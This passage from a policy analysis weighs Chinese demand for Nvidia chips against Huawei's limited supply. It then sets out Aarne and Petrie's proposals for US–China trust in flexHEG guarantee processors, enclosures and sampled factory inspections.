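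But Chinese AI developers still seem to want Nvidia's chips. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers who pay that much, usually without a warranty, presumably don't consider a Huawei chip an equal substitute. The previously mentioned analysis of published model weights also found signs of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek V4. Buyers could use these chips without reporting to anyone, so this evidence doesn't show that they would accept a location check.

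Performance and software help explain the preference. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was somewhat slower than Nvidia's H100 and less than half as fast as Nvidia's B200. Huawei made up for this by linking 384 of its chips into one system, which uses much more power, though a customer with cheap electricity may accept that. Switching software is a more lasting obstacle, because developers have spent almost two decades writing programs for Nvidia's CUDA system and would have to adapt and retest them.

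Limited supply is the strongest evidence against a rapid switch to Chinese chips. If Huawei had exported every chip it shipped in the last quarter of 2025, it would have replaced about 4.5% of Nvidia's shipments and left its Chinese customers with none. Epoch found no evidence of significant Huawei sales outside China. The Taiwanese news report *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (聯合新聞網, 2026) says China's three big foundries together held 8.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7% in 2022. They have grown, but TSMC has grown faster. Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* quotes a US warning from May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules.

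A modest location check is unlikely to drive many buyers outside China to Huawei in the next year or two, even if some want to switch, because Huawei has so few chips to sell. An off-switch under American control would give governments a much stronger reason to leave American suppliers, and they might start funding alternatives years before these were competitive. Huawei's output has probably grown since 2025, and if it keeps growing, limited supply will be less of an obstacle to switching.

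### Could the United States and China trust the same device?

Even if a mandate covered 97% of new computing power, the remaining 3% could be enough to train a leading model. In one quarter, Huawei shipped the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, the number used in the earlier example of a large training run. American companies would also object to limits that didn't apply to their Chinese rivals, and China has no way to confirm that American companies obey them. Export controls can reduce the number of chips China has, but they can't make Chinese factories add a safety feature. Only an agreement between the two governments could bring both supply chains under the same rules.

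Aarne and Petrie examine how rivals might come to trust one flexHEG device, the sealed accelerator with a guarantee processor. Adapting an existing security processor would be quickest, preferably one with a public design such as OpenTitan. Commercial designs are often tied to the manufacturer's other technology, and their makers rarely plan for an attack by a government. Even a public design could contain a subtle, deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA weakened two American encryption standards.

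A joint design would reduce that risk, because engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure. Engineers can check much of a processor's logic mathematically, but they have no comparable way to prove that a physical barrier will hold.

If the two sides couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Both processors would check every job, and the device would lock if their answers differed. A backdoor in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching flaw. Each side could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10% of the device's cost. But the arrangement would let each side disable the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong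 answers, which would lock the device.

In another version, China would make the enclosures for American chips and the United States would make them for Chinese chips, so each country would want the enclosures it makes to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't use this approach for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw in the processor's licensing functions could let one country restrict the other's computing power.

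Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Inspectors from each bloc could be present during production, and a random process could decide which laboratory tests each batch and which customer receives it. Inspectors would then examine a small sample in great detail. If they take a fraction p of the finished devices and someone has altered n of them,

chance of sampling at least one altered device = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

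Sampling one device in every thousand gives a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there are 1,000 of them, over 99% if there are 5,000, but only 1% if there are ten. Sampling therefore protects well against a secret training cluster but poorly against the theft of a powerful model, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device might be enough.

An agreement would face political problems that better engineering can't remove. A country with its own factories could start making chips without the feature, and existing devices couldn't prevent this, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating which chips need the feature. Inspectors at SMIC would see which machines it uses, and China might fear that the United States would use this information to tighten the controls in the Match Act. A complete register would have to include smuggled chips, whose owners have good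 reason to hide them and their suppliers, so it might need an amnesty.

Neither government could be certain that the other had no secret data centres. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for them, much as they have helped to find undeclared nuclear sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues also base their proposal on the concentration of the supply chain, but they don't assume the political will for it exists.

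The flexHEG device doesn't exist yet either. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could begin with an interim standard based on current technology, which they describe as better than nothing, and replace it once both sides have a design they trust.
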